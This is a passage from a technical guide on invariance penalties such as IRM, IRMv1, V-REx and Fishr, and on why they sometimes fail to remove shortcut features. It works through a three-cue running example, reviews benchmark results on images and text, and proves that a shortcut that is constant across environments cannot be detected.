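If the developer already suspects a particular cue, they can change it in the input and see how much each model's output changes. Recolouring a digit should often change the ERM model's prediction but rarely the penalized model's. If the developer doesn't yet suspect a cue, they can collect the training examples on which the two models disagree and look for what those examples have in common. Suppose that in Colored MNIST one model followed colour exactly and the other followed shape exactly. They would disagree on the 30% to 35% of training images in which colour and shape indicate different labels.

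The drop in training accuracy, 16.6 percentage points in Colored MNIST, roughly indicates how much the cues the model stopped using had contributed. A drop can also mean that training went badly or that the penalty removed a core feature. The greyscale model rules out these explanations in Colored MNIST, but most real data sets have no such reference. For text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* generates controlled training sets in which the shortcuts differ in strength.

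The comparison can only reveal cues that the two models treat differently. The running example shows which cues those are.

### The three cues under each penalty

Take the running example and predict the label with a linear score

$$s = cC + aA + gG,$$

using squared error as the loss. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. With unlimited data and very strong penalties, the three methods arrive at the following weights.

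| Method | $c$ | $a$ | $g$ | Error, environment 1 | Error, environment 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| V-REx | 0.29 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| IRMv1 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

In the ERM row, the error rises by about 0.05 for every five percentage points that A's agreement with the label falls. V-REx is designed to remove this trend. If A agreed with the label only 10% of the time and nothing else changed, the error would be 1.07, which is worse than always predicting zero.

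For V-REx, the difference between the two errors works out to

$$R^1 - R^2 = 0.4\,a\,(0.5c + 0.7g - 1).$$

The penalty is zero if $a=0$ or if $0.5c+0.7g=1$. Meeting the second condition requires weights so large that the error is at least 0.77, so V-REx sets $a=0$ and drops A. Full IRM, which doesn't restrict the classifier, produces the same score. The fall in A's weight from 0.42 under ERM to zero under V-REx correctly identifies A as the environment-dependent shortcut.

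The same comparison would give no reason to suspect G, the other shortcut. Removing A has made the model more dependent on G, whose weight rises from 0.42 to 0.60 because it partly replaces A as a predictor of the label. G now outweighs C, so the score always has the same sign as G. If A and G both lose their connection with the label in deployment, the V-REx model will be right 50% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the ERM model.

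### A zero penalty with the shortcut still in use

IRMv1 reduces A's weight but keeps more than half of it. A stronger penalty would not help, because the penalty is already exactly zero at these weights, which the table rounds to two decimals.

With squared loss, IRMv1's penalty is zero if $\mathbb{E}_e[s^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[sY]$ in every environment. Write $r_e$ for the average of A times the label, which is 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.6 in environment 2. The condition becomes

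$$c^2 + a^2 + g^2 + 0.7cg - 0.5c - 0.7g \;+\; r_e\, a\,(c + 1.4g - 1) = 0 .$$

It has to hold for both values of $r_e$, so the factor that multiplies $r_e$ must be zero. Either $a=0$, as intended, or $c+1.4g=1$. In the second case the rest of the equation gives

$$a^2 = 0.5 - (c^2 + g^2 + 0.7cg),$$

and the average error is $0.5 - 0.7a$. Training therefore makes $a$ as large as the equation allows, which happens at $c=0.258$, $a=0.238$ and $g=0.530$. The average error there is 0.33. The best solution without A also has zero penalty, but its error is 0.44, so IRMv1 prefers the one with A.

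This works because A's reliability affects both sides of the condition. When A agrees with the label more often, $\mathbb{E}_e[sY]$ rises, and so does $\mathbb{E}_e[s^2]$, because A then also agrees more often with C and G. At $c+1.4g=1$ the two rise by the same amount, so the best overall scale for the score doesn't depend on A's reliability.

Adding environments that differ only in A doesn't remove the zero-penalty solution that uses A, because that solution doesn't depend on $r_e$. The added environments affect only which zero-penalty solution has the lower error. IRMv1 keeps A if A's agreement, averaged over the environments, is above about 63%, and gives A a negative weight if the average is below about 37%. More environments can help when there are too few for the number of shortcuts, a separate problem that *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski,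 2020) analyses for linear models.

The loophole depends on G. With only C and A in the score, the second case would require $c=1$ and $a^2=-0.5$, which is impossible. Every zero-penalty solution then has $a=0$, so IRMv1 drops A as intended. In this example, the global shortcut G passes the check and also makes it possible for the environment-dependent shortcut A to pass.

### How IRMv1 differs from full IRM

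Kamath and colleagues discovered this kind of solution, which answered the question Arjovsky and colleagues had left open. Their example has two cues and no global shortcut. The first cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. They evaluated each predictor in an environment where the second cue agrees only 10% of the time. The losses below are half the squared error, as in their paper.

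| Method | Weight on invariant cue | Weight on varying cue | Loss when the varying cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1, strong penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Here the penalty makes things worse, because IRMv1 relies on the varying cue more than ERM does. The weight on that cue rises steadily as $\lambda$ increases from zero. Adding training environments doesn't change the result as long as the varying cue agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

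Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out when such solutions exist. If the invariant cue agrees with the label with probability $p$, the condition for squared loss is

$$(2p-1)^2 > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

so $p$ must be above 85.4% (or below 14.6%, for a cue that usually disagrees). The left-hand side is the share of the label's variance that the cue explains. The same algebra covers several invariant cues if we replace it with the share that they explain together. In the running example C explains 25% and G 49%, both below the threshold. Together they explain 56%, which is why the loophole appears only when both are present.

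The loophole in IRMv1 therefore appears when the invariant cues predict the label well. In Colored MNIST, the benchmark that made IRMv1 well known, the only invariant cue is shape, which explains 25% of the variance because of the label noise. IRMv1 and full IRM therefore agree on this benchmark. Kamath and colleagues found similar solutions for logistic loss, a common loss for yes-or-no labels, but only when the invariant cue agreed with the label more than 92.3% of the time.

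*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) traces the problem to the restriction on the classifier. Full IRM requires that no function of the representation improve the predictions in any environment, while IRMv1 only rules out improvements by rescaling. The paper describes this fragility as a fundamental design flaw of IRM, because IRM tries to obtain invariance indirectly, through the classifier. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* lists several later methods that build on the IRMv1 penalty. Developers who use one of these methods should check whether it has the same gap.

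The failure was milder with real networks. Kamath and colleagues built a Colored MNIST with the agreement rates of their two-cue example and trained fully connected networks on it. IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM in the test environment, whereas the exact solution implies it should do worse. The failure was clearest when the network processed digit and colour separately and colour was the invariant cue.

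They also found that when several predictors are invariant, full IRM selects the one with the lowest training loss, which may not be the best in deployment. In their example, two features each have a stable relation to the label but cannot be combined into an invariant predictor. A predictor based on the first has the same loss in every environment. IRM instead selects one based on the second, which has slightly lower loss in all the training environments but higher loss elsewhere.

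### Testing the label given the score

A small penalty is therefore not enough evidence that a trained model is invariant. The developer should test the model's score like a named feature, by comparing how often the label is positive in each environment among examples with the same score. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted this for Colored MNIST. The environments' curves were closer together for the IRM model than for the ERM model, though they still differed at extreme scores, where there were few examples.

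In the running example, this test exposes the IRMv1 solution. The table lists four of the eight combinations of cues, and the other four are their mirror images.

| C, A, G | Score | Positive labels, environment 1 | Positive labels, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 1.03 | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| +, −, + | 0.55 | 65.4% | 81.0% |
| −, +, + | 0.51 | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| −, −, + | 0.03 | 17.3% | 32.1% |

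Among examples with a score of 0.55, 65% have a positive label in environment 1 and 81% do in environment 2. Each combination of cues gives a different score, so testing the score is the same as testing the set {A, C, G} and is just as likely to detect A.

The comparison has to be fine-grained, though. If the developer puts the nearly equal scores 0.51 and 0.55 into one bin, the label is positive in exactly 85% of cases in both environments. Grouping 0.03 with −0.03 likewise gives 50% in both. With bins 0.2 wide and the middle one centred on zero, the only remaining differences are 99.4% versus 98.6% for the highest scores and 0.6% versus 1.4% for the lowest. Most people looking at a plot of these rates would call the model invariant.

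A second check avoids this by returning to the definition of IRM. The developer freezes the trained network and, for each environment, fits a separate, flexible classifier on the network's internal representation. If any of these clearly outperforms the shared classifier on new examples from its own environment, the representation still carries something that depends on the environment. Kamath and colleagues suggest a similar training method, in which the shared classifier must come within a small margin of each environment's best. They describe implementing it in practice as an open problem, but the check is easy because it only requires fitting a few classifiers once, after training.

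The V-REx score passes both checks, because it depends only on C and G, which form an invariant set.

### Small samples and memorized examples

These calculations assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, the measured agreement rates in each environment differ slightly from the true ones, so a truly invariant predictor no longer has a penalty of exactly zero. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by shifting the rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. With an unlimited penalty, the only remaining solution was to output zero for every input. A moderate $\lambda$ still gave a useful predictor, so a stronger penalty is not always better.

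The penalty cannot be too weak either. For the ERM solution in the running example, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is −0.017 in environment 1 and +0.017 in environment 2. The squares are about 0.0003, while the average error is 0.31, so $\lambda$ must be in the hundreds or thousands to have much effect. A derivative that small is also hard to estimate from a few hundred cases. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that with too little data per environment, IRMv1 can end with a penalty close to zero and still not be invariant, even when there are enough environments.

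Large networks pose a further problem because they can memorize their training examples. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, describes a network that learns "green means cow" for most of its pictures and memorizes the cows on beaches. Its training error is zero in every environment. V-REx then has no differences between losses to penalize, and IRMv1 has nothing to penalize either, because rescaling the network's output cannot reduce the loss. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) cites earlier proofs that IRMv1 and ERM have the same set of solutions when zero training loss is achievable.

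Developers can spot this from the training accuracy. In Colored MNIST, a model that ignores colour and has not memorized anything cannot exceed about 75% on the training images, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. The IRM model's 70.8% is consistent with that limit. A penalized model with nearly perfect training accuracy on noisy labels has probably memorized them, and its penalty is then uninformative. The developer should compute the penalty and test the score on held-out examples from each environment, which the network cannot have memorized.

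## How invariance penalties perform on real and semi-real data

Penalized models often dropped a shortcut that researchers had planted with a different strength in each environment. When the environments were different data sources, these models rarely did much better than ERM. In many of the successes, researchers also used test data to choose the penalty strength, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut usually has no such data.

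### The early benchmarks

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) built six small problems to check whether a method can ignore a shortcut. Each has three environments with 10,000 examples, five core features and five shortcut features. In the test data they shuffled the shortcut features across examples, so only a model that ignores those features can reach the lowest error. One problem is a regression whose inputs include both causes and effects of the label, one imitates the cows and camels example, and one has a shortcut that separates the classes more widely than the core features do. The other three repeat these problems with all the features mixed together, so that no single column is a core feature.

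None of the three invariance methods passed all six tests. IRMv1 came close to the best possible error only on the regression problem and its mixed version. On the cows-and-camels problem, its error rates in the three environments were 43%, 50% and 42%, about what a classifier that uses only the background would get. A classifier that used the animal features could have made no errors, but their values are a hundred times smaller than those of the background, so a model can use them only with very large weights. On the third problem, IRMv1 was wrong about half the time, but it did well once the number of environments reached about six, one more than the number of shortcut features.

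The DomainBed benchmark did the most to lower expectations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used it to compare nine training methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image data sets. The study held out one environment at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 randomly chosen settings for each method. It trained 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialized methods. On PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM's average accuracy in the held-out environment was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier published result. Part of that lead came from using a larger network and randomly altering the training images.

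DomainBed measures accuracy in a new environment, not whether a method detects shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every data set except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the label. If so, a penalty on changes in that relation would have little effect.

Later comparisons fit this reading. *WILDS*, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, found no consistent advantage for IRM, according to the literature review in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. The same review describes a 2021 study of language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary text genres, but it helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

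### Planted shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* takes that second approach further. The researchers kept a pretrained language model (DistilBERT) fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. The tasks were to predict whether an Amazon book review was helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. They created shortcuts in three ways:

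- *A word that depends on the label.* They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" throughout the text. It matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- *A word that depends on a hidden cause.* A hidden variable biased the labels, and the inserted word revealed that variable with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other.
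- *Selective sampling.* They kept texts so that an existing property, such as star rating or length, fitted the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other.

The shortcut was completely reversed in the test data. The table shows the percentage of correct test predictions for ERM, then IRMv1.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word from label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
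| Word from hidden cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selective sampling | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, but its accuracy on validation data with the original shortcut was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points lower. With the label-dependent word, its accuracy on book reviews fell from 75.8% on the validation data to 67.2% after the reversal, so the classifier probably still gave the word some weight.

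The middle row deserves less confidence. When the study compares penalty strengths on the hidden-cause shortcut, ERM beats every IRMv1 setting in all 12 combinations of data set and label noise, although the text states that IRM consistently wins. The researchers also fixed the penalty weight at $\lambda=100$ after comparing accuracies on the reversed test data, so the table shows how well IRMv1 can do when the reversal is known in advance.

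Two further experiments used less artificial cues. In short biographies, a person's gender matched the usual gender of the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When the test data reversed this pattern, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% under ERM to 79% under IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, it rose from 8% to only 47%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

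The other experiment put actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. The names appeared in 5% of training reviews. They matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The researchers then inserted the misleading name into test reviews and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Model | Fall for negative reviews | Fall for positive reviews | Average fall |
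|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.1 points | 15.1 points | 18.6 points |
| IRMv1, λ = 75 | 12.4 points | −0.1 points | 6.1 points |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 14.8 points | −5.1 points | 4.9 points |

At the strongest penalty, the classifier still relies on Morgan Freeman's name and has started to treat Adam Sandler's name as a sign of a positive review. These two errors partly cancel in the average, which makes this setting look best. A developer who tests a suspected cue this way should therefore look at each class separately.

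### The range of useful penalty strengths

A penalty must be strong enough to remove the shortcut but weak enough to keep the core feature. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, calculate when such a range exists, using Landau theory, which physicists developed for phenomena such as magnetism. A magnet loses its magnetization completely above a critical temperature. Under some penalties, a feature's weight likewise falls to exactly zero at a critical penalty strength. In their simplest model this is

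$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ is the average product of the feature and the label, which measures how well the feature predicts the label. The constant $\mu$ is the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The sensitivity $\gamma$ measures how much the feature differs between environments on the quantity that the invariance penalty compares. Any invariance penalty strength above the shortcut's critical value and below the core feature's removes the shortcut and keeps the core feature.

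In the running example, $a$ averages 0.7 for the environment-dependent shortcut A and is 0.5 for the core feature C. If the weight decay is 0.2 and the sensitivities are 1 for A and 0.01 for C, the critical strengths are 2.25 and 105, so a wide range of penalty strengths removes A and keeps C. If C's sensitivity were 0.5, its critical strength would be 2.1, and the penalty would remove C before A. The global shortcut G has a sensitivity of zero, so no penalty strength removes it.

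Sampling noise gives even a stable core feature some measured sensitivity. For a penalty on differences between feature averages, Wang and colleagues measured a core feature sensitivity of 0.029 with 256 examples per environment and 0.0005 with 8,192. At $\lambda=100$, the penalty adds 2.9 to the core feature's weight decay of 0.2 with the smaller sample, but only 0.05 with the larger one. The useful range of $\lambda$ is therefore narrower for small data sets.

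In the simple model, IRMv1 and V-REx have no such critical strength, at least when a model that ignores all features has the same loss in every environment. They shrink the shortcut's weight gradually and leave some of it at any finite penalty strength, so a small remaining response to a cue does not mean that training with these methods went wrong.

### The corner-marker experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST digits with the same noisy labels as Colored MNIST, but used a bright patch in the upper left corner as the shortcut. The patch agreed with the label in 83% to 87% of images across four training environments, and in 15% of test images. In one version of the experiment, all four environments contained the same digit images, so only the patch differed. In the other, each environment had different handwritten images, matched for digit and label.

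In the table, "Patch response" is how much adding the patch changes the model's output, relative to ERM. The other two measurements are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. "Digit AUC" is measured on the digit alone, using the labels before noise was added. "Test AUC" is measured on the images with the reversed patch, where a perfect digit classifier would reach 0.75 because of the noise. Fishr is a penalty that compares the variance of the loss gradients across environments.

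| Images | Model | Patch response | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | V-REx, λ = 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx, λ = 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr, λ = 1 million | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different | Fishr, λ = 10 million | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

With identical images, V-REx removed nearly all use of the patch and kept the digit. Several other penalties did too, though IRMv1 began to lose the digit earlier in its sweep. With different images, only a very narrow range of penalty strengths removed use of the patch while keeping the digit. Raising Fishr's strength tenfold removed most of the remaining patch response but damaged the digit feature and did not improve the test result.

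Hospitals don't share patients, so the version with different images is more realistic. But it had only a quarter as many images per environment, which may explain some of the difference.

On different images, V-REx had a patch response of 9%, but its test AUC was barely above guessing. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty had also shrunk the score differences between digits, so even a small response to the patch could change which image ranked higher. A developer should therefore compare a cue's effect with the spread of the same model's scores, as well as with its effect under ERM.

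### Clinical notes from different sources

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ERM, IRM and 16 other methods on text from different sources. Two of the three data sets contain clinical notes, labeled for drug abuse or the patient's death, and the third combines two collections of online hate speech. The researchers resampled each data set so that the label was positive in about 20% of texts from one source and 80% from the other, then reversed these rates for the test. The sources and their writing styles are real, but the researchers set the correlation between source and label.

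The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of source and label where the model is least accurate. Downsampling means discarding training texts until both sources have the same share of positive labels, then training as usual.

| Method | Drug abuse | Death | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
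| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

IRM's gains of two or three points are no larger than the variation between random seeds. Downsampling did better on all three data sets.

The invariance condition probably explains part of this. If each source is an environment, a writing style that identifies the source satisfies the condition, just as a hospital's own metal token does. A model that ignored the source would violate the condition, because positive labels are more common in one source than in the other. When sources differ mainly in how common the label is, a developer should balance the labels first rather than expect IRM to remove the source cue.

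### How validation data can bring the shortcut back

To choose a penalty strength, a developer usually trains several models and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If that data comes from the training environments, it contains the same shortcuts. In the running example, suppose A agrees with the label only 10% of the time in deployment, while C and G stay as they were. The percentages of correct predictions would then be:

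| Model | Validation data from training environments | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.4 | 67.0 |
| V-REx, very strong penalty | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The developer would choose ERM, which still uses the shortcut that the penalty had removed. The same thing can happen within a single training run when the developer picks the intermediate version of a model with the highest validation accuracy. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that versions with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test environment, and attributes this largely to the shortcut in the validation data. Aubin and colleagues also chose settings using data from the training environments, which may have contributed to the poor results on their unit tests.

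Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe an alternative called leave-one-domain-out validation. The developer holds back each environment in turn, trains on the rest, and averages the accuracies on the held-back environments. This needs at least three environments, because a penalty on differences between environments requires at least two for training. It also needs an environment where the shortcut is weak. In the running example, the ERM rule is right in $63.75\% + 0.325\,q$ of cases, where $q$ is the percentage of cases in which A agrees with the label. V-REx is right in 85% regardless of $q$. V-REx therefore scores higher on a held-back environment only if A agrees with the label there less than about 65% of the time.

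If the developer already suspects a cue, worst-group accuracy on the training environments is a better criterion. Where A disagrees with the label, the ERM rule is right 64% of the time and the V-REx rule 85%. Average accuracy can hide such differences even on test data. Zhou and colleagues observed a gap between average and worst-group accuracy for IRM on Colored MNIST.

Labelled cases from the deployment site are the most direct guide for choosing a model, but once the developer has used them for that, they are no longer a fair test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers disclose when they have used test data to select a model and limit how often they consult it. This information is the first thing to look for when judging a published claim about a penalty.

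### Setting the strength and the starting time

A developer who wants to find shortcuts rather than deploy the penalized model doesn't have to choose a single penalty strength. The developer can learn more by training models at a wide range of strengths and recording how their response to each suspected cue changes. A cue that loses influence at low strengths, while the others keep theirs, is a good candidate for an environment-dependent shortcut.

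The range of $\lambda$ should increase by a factor of about ten at each step, because useful values vary so widely. In the experiments above, they went from 10 for the actors' names to 30,000 for V-REx on the corner patch, and Fishr needed 30 million with identical images. The best value also depends on how common the cue is. When the actors' names appeared in 10% of training reviews, test accuracy was highest at $\lambda=10$; when they appeared in 25%, it was highest between 25 and 50.

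Researchers still have no reliable rule for when to switch the penalty on. Early in training, a strong penalty can push the network towards a constant output before it has learned any useful feature. If the developer waits too long, a large network may already have memorized its examples. Wang and colleagues always applied the penalty from the first step, and V-REx still worked with identical digits, so a delay is not always necessary. The safest course is to try both an immediate and a delayed start, with several random seeds each, and to distrust a finding that appears under only one of the two starts.

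### What failures look like in the logs

The signs below assume that the developer has trained an ERM model for comparison and logs accuracy, loss and penalty separately for each environment.

| Failure | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Penalty too weak | Accuracy and responses to known cues are almost the same as under ERM |
| Constant output | The penalty is near zero, but accuracy is near 50% and log loss near 0.69 on a balanced yes-or-no task |
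| Core feature lost | The response to the shortcut falls, and so does accuracy on examples without the shortcut |
| Cue reversed | A misleading cue lowers accuracy for one class and raises it for the other |
| Selection favours the shortcut | Validation accuracy falls as the penalty rises, and the selected strength is the lowest one tried |
| Unstable training | Results differ widely between random seeds |

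The instability of V-REx on the corner patch with different images is typical. Its test AUC ranged from 0.505 to 0.637 across five seeds with the same data and settings.

If the training environments are very similar and a shortcut gives a low loss in all of them, the IRMv1 penalty can stay small throughout training even though the model relies on the shortcut, so these logs will not show the problem. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* shows that the penalty may then become large in a test environment. A developer can detect the problem only by computing the penalty on labelled data from an environment not used in training, and only if the shortcut behaves differently there.

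## Why a shortcut that is constant across environments passes

Even settings that fix a weak penalty or an unstable training run cannot make an invariance test reject the global shortcut G, because G has the property the test checks for.

### The proof

By definition, a global shortcut G has the same relation to the label in every training environment, so it satisfies the invariance condition. Because the null hypothesis of invariance is true for G, a valid test at the 5% level rejects it at most 5% of the time, however large the sample.

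For the training penalties, the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that C, G and the label have the same joint distribution in both environments, as they do in the running example. Any predictor that uses only C and G then has the same average loss in both environments, so V-REx has no variance to penalize. The best predictor of this kind is also the same in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's constraint, and the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is zero.

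Someone who looks only at C, G and the label cannot tell the two environments apart. Comparing them is like splitting one hospital's records in two at random and comparing the halves.

The test checks whether the relation between G and the label differs between these environments, and it correctly finds no difference. If the analyst then concludes that G is not a shortcut, that conclusion is the error. A larger sample would not fix it, though it would fix a test that misses the environment-dependent shortcut A because the sample is too small.

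*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* considers a stricter test, which requires the whole joint distribution of the label and the representation to be equal across environments. This would solve the paper's example in which IRM picks the worse of two invariant predictors, but G still passes.

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, compare three kinds of distributional invariance that researchers have built into training methods:

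- the feature has the same distribution in every environment;
- the feature has the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label;
- the label has the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same feature value, which is the invariance condition used so far.

G satisfies all three, since each of them follows from a constant joint distribution.

### Two worlds with identical training data

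The argument so far covers methods that compare environments. A stronger argument covers every method that uses only the training data. It uses two hypothetical worlds that produce exactly the same data but differ in which cue is the core feature.

In world 1, a fair coin decides the core feature, C, and the label copies C with probability 75%. G then copies the label with probability 85% in both environments, while A copies the label with probability 90% in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2.

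In world 2, G is the core feature. The coin determines G, and the label copies G with probability 85%. C then copies the label with probability 75%, and A behaves as before.

The causal graphs, leaving out A, are $C \rightarrow Y \rightarrow G$ and $G \rightarrow Y \rightarrow C$. The corresponding probabilities are

$$P(C)\,P(Y \mid C)\,P(G \mid Y) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G)\,P(Y \mid G)\,P(C \mid Y).$$

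Each combination of values for C, G and the label has the same probability in both worlds. For example, the chance that all three are positive is $0.5 \times 0.75 \times 0.85 \approx 0.319$ in world 1 and $0.5 \times 0.85 \times 0.75$ in world 2. Since A depends on the label in the same way in both worlds, the two worlds produce the same distribution of training data in each environment.

A learning method that receives the same data in both worlds returns the same predictor or, if it makes random choices, returns each predictor with the same probability. It therefore cannot reliably return C in world 1 and G in world 2.

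How much this lowers accuracy depends on deployment. Suppose that in each world the core feature keeps its relation to the label, the other cue reverses, and A becomes random. In world 1, where C is the core feature, C still agrees with the label 75% of the time and G agrees only 15% of the time. In world 2, where G is the core feature, G still agrees 85% of the time and C only 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

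| Rule | Deployment in world 1 | Deployment in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow C | 75 | 25 |
| Follow G | 15 | 85 |
| Follow both when they agree, otherwise guess | 45 | 55 |

Each row adds up to 100, as would the row for any other rule, because the deployment data in world 2 are those of world 1 with every label flipped. A rule that is right about a case in one world is therefore wrong about the same case in the other, so no method can beat guessing on average over the two worlds.

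A complete reversal is the worst case. If the unreliable cue instead stops predicting the label, following C is right 75% of the time in world 1 and 50% in world 2, while following G is right 50% of the time in world 1 and 85% in world 2. The developer still needs to know which world they are in to choose the better cue.

The worlds can have the same causal graph. In the bird photographs described earlier, whether the core feature is the bird's body or the background depends on the classifier's purpose, even if the photographs and labels are identical.

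Zhao uses the same kind of proof for inputs that never occur in training. Two labelling rules can agree on every input in the training distribution and disagree on all others. The training data are the same under both rules, so no learner can guarantee a low error under both. The star-and-moon pictures are an example, because no training picture shows a star in the top left. The running example is different because every combination of C, A and G occurs in training. The two-worlds argument still applies to it because familiar combinations change meaning in deployment.

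The zero-diversity result of Zhou and colleagues is a formal counterpart to this argument for linear models with Gaussian noise. *ZIN* (2022) proves that some invariant features cannot be identified in certain cases without recorded environments.

To choose between the worlds, a developer has to add something that is not in the data. It may be an assumption about how causes produce their effects. For example, some statistical methods for continuous features use the shape of the noise to infer which way a causal arrow points. More often, it is knowledge of what the cue is. A radiologist who learns that G is a metal token on the X-ray knows that it should not decide a diagnosis, but she could not have learned this from the agreement rates alone.

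### More data from the same environments

With 1,000 cases per environment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between G's two agreement rates extends about 3.1 percentage points on either side of the estimate. With 100,000, it extends about 0.3 points, and the estimate itself is closer to zero. More data therefore gives the analyst stronger evidence that G is stable in these environments, which is true, but it does not help the analyst detect that G is a shortcut.

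More data can even make it more certain that a model adopts the shortcut. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses a simple learner that has only two rules to choose from, "follow the core feature" and "follow the shortcut", and keeps the one with fewer training errors. Write $\gamma$ for the correlation between the core feature and the label, and $\bar\rho$ for the shortcut's average correlation with the label in training. For cues coded +1 or −1 with balanced labels, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one, so $\gamma = 0.5$ for C and $\bar\rho = 0.7$ for G. If $\bar\rho > \gamma$, the learner picks the shortcut with probability at least

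$$1 - \exp\!\big(-n(\bar\rho - \gamma)^2/8\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases. For G against C, this is at least 86% with 400 cases and more than 99.99% with 2,000.

### More environments

Suppose the developer adds a third hospital, where A agrees with the label 60% of the time and everything else is unchanged. This strengthens the evidence against A, but C, G and the label still have the same joint distribution in every hospital. The proof therefore still applies, as it would with a hundred such hospitals.

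If G instead agrees with the label only 70% of the time in the third hospital, the test rejects it, because with 1,000 cases from each hospital the difference from 85% is about eight standard errors. C is then the only one of the three cues that passes.

G can fail the test when used alone even if it arises from the label in the same way in every environment. This happened in the earlier variant, where C was positive less often in environment 2, but the set {C, G} still passed. To rule G out of a model that also uses C, some environment must change G's relation to the label among cases with the same value of C.

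*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves a theorem that seems at first to give a stronger guarantee. It assumes that the features and labels take finitely many values, and that the environments are described by a single continuous parameter. It also assumes that the probabilities vary analytically with this parameter, which means so smoothly that their values on any short interval determine their values everywhere. Under these assumptions, almost any two settings of the parameter are enough to find every representation that is invariant across all the environments.

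The running example meets these conditions, with A's agreement rate as the varying parameter. Two environments are therefore enough to reveal everything that stays invariant as that rate varies, which correctly includes G. Varying the rate never produces an environment in which G changes, so the theorem doesn't cover such environments.

Without the smoothness condition, even the guarantee about the dial fails. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are only required to change without jumps, a developer could observe every setting in the first quarter of the dial, which is infinitely many environments, and still accept a relation that is not invariant further along. This is possible because a relation can be constant over the observed range and begin to change just beyond it.

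### The lowest training loss favours the shortcut

Requiring invariance rules out some predictors, and training then selects the one with the lowest loss among the rest. In the running example, this selection favours G.

The best linear score on C and G is $s = 0.29\,C + 0.60\,G$, the same score that V-REx and full IRM arrived at earlier. If $r$ is the correlation between G and the label in deployment, and C keeps its training behaviour, the average squared error of this score is

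$$R(r) = 1.152 - 1.023\,r.$$

In training $r=0.7$, which gives 0.44. The table compares this score with the other invariant choices.

| Invariant predictor | Training | G unrelated to the label in deployment | G reversed in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| G alone | 0.51 | 1.49 | 2.47 |
| C and G | 0.44 | 1.15 | 1.87 |

All four rows have an invariance penalty of zero, so changing the penalty strength cannot change their order, and the selected predictor is the one in the last row. Even if G only loses its connection with the label, this predictor has a larger error than one that ignores every cue.

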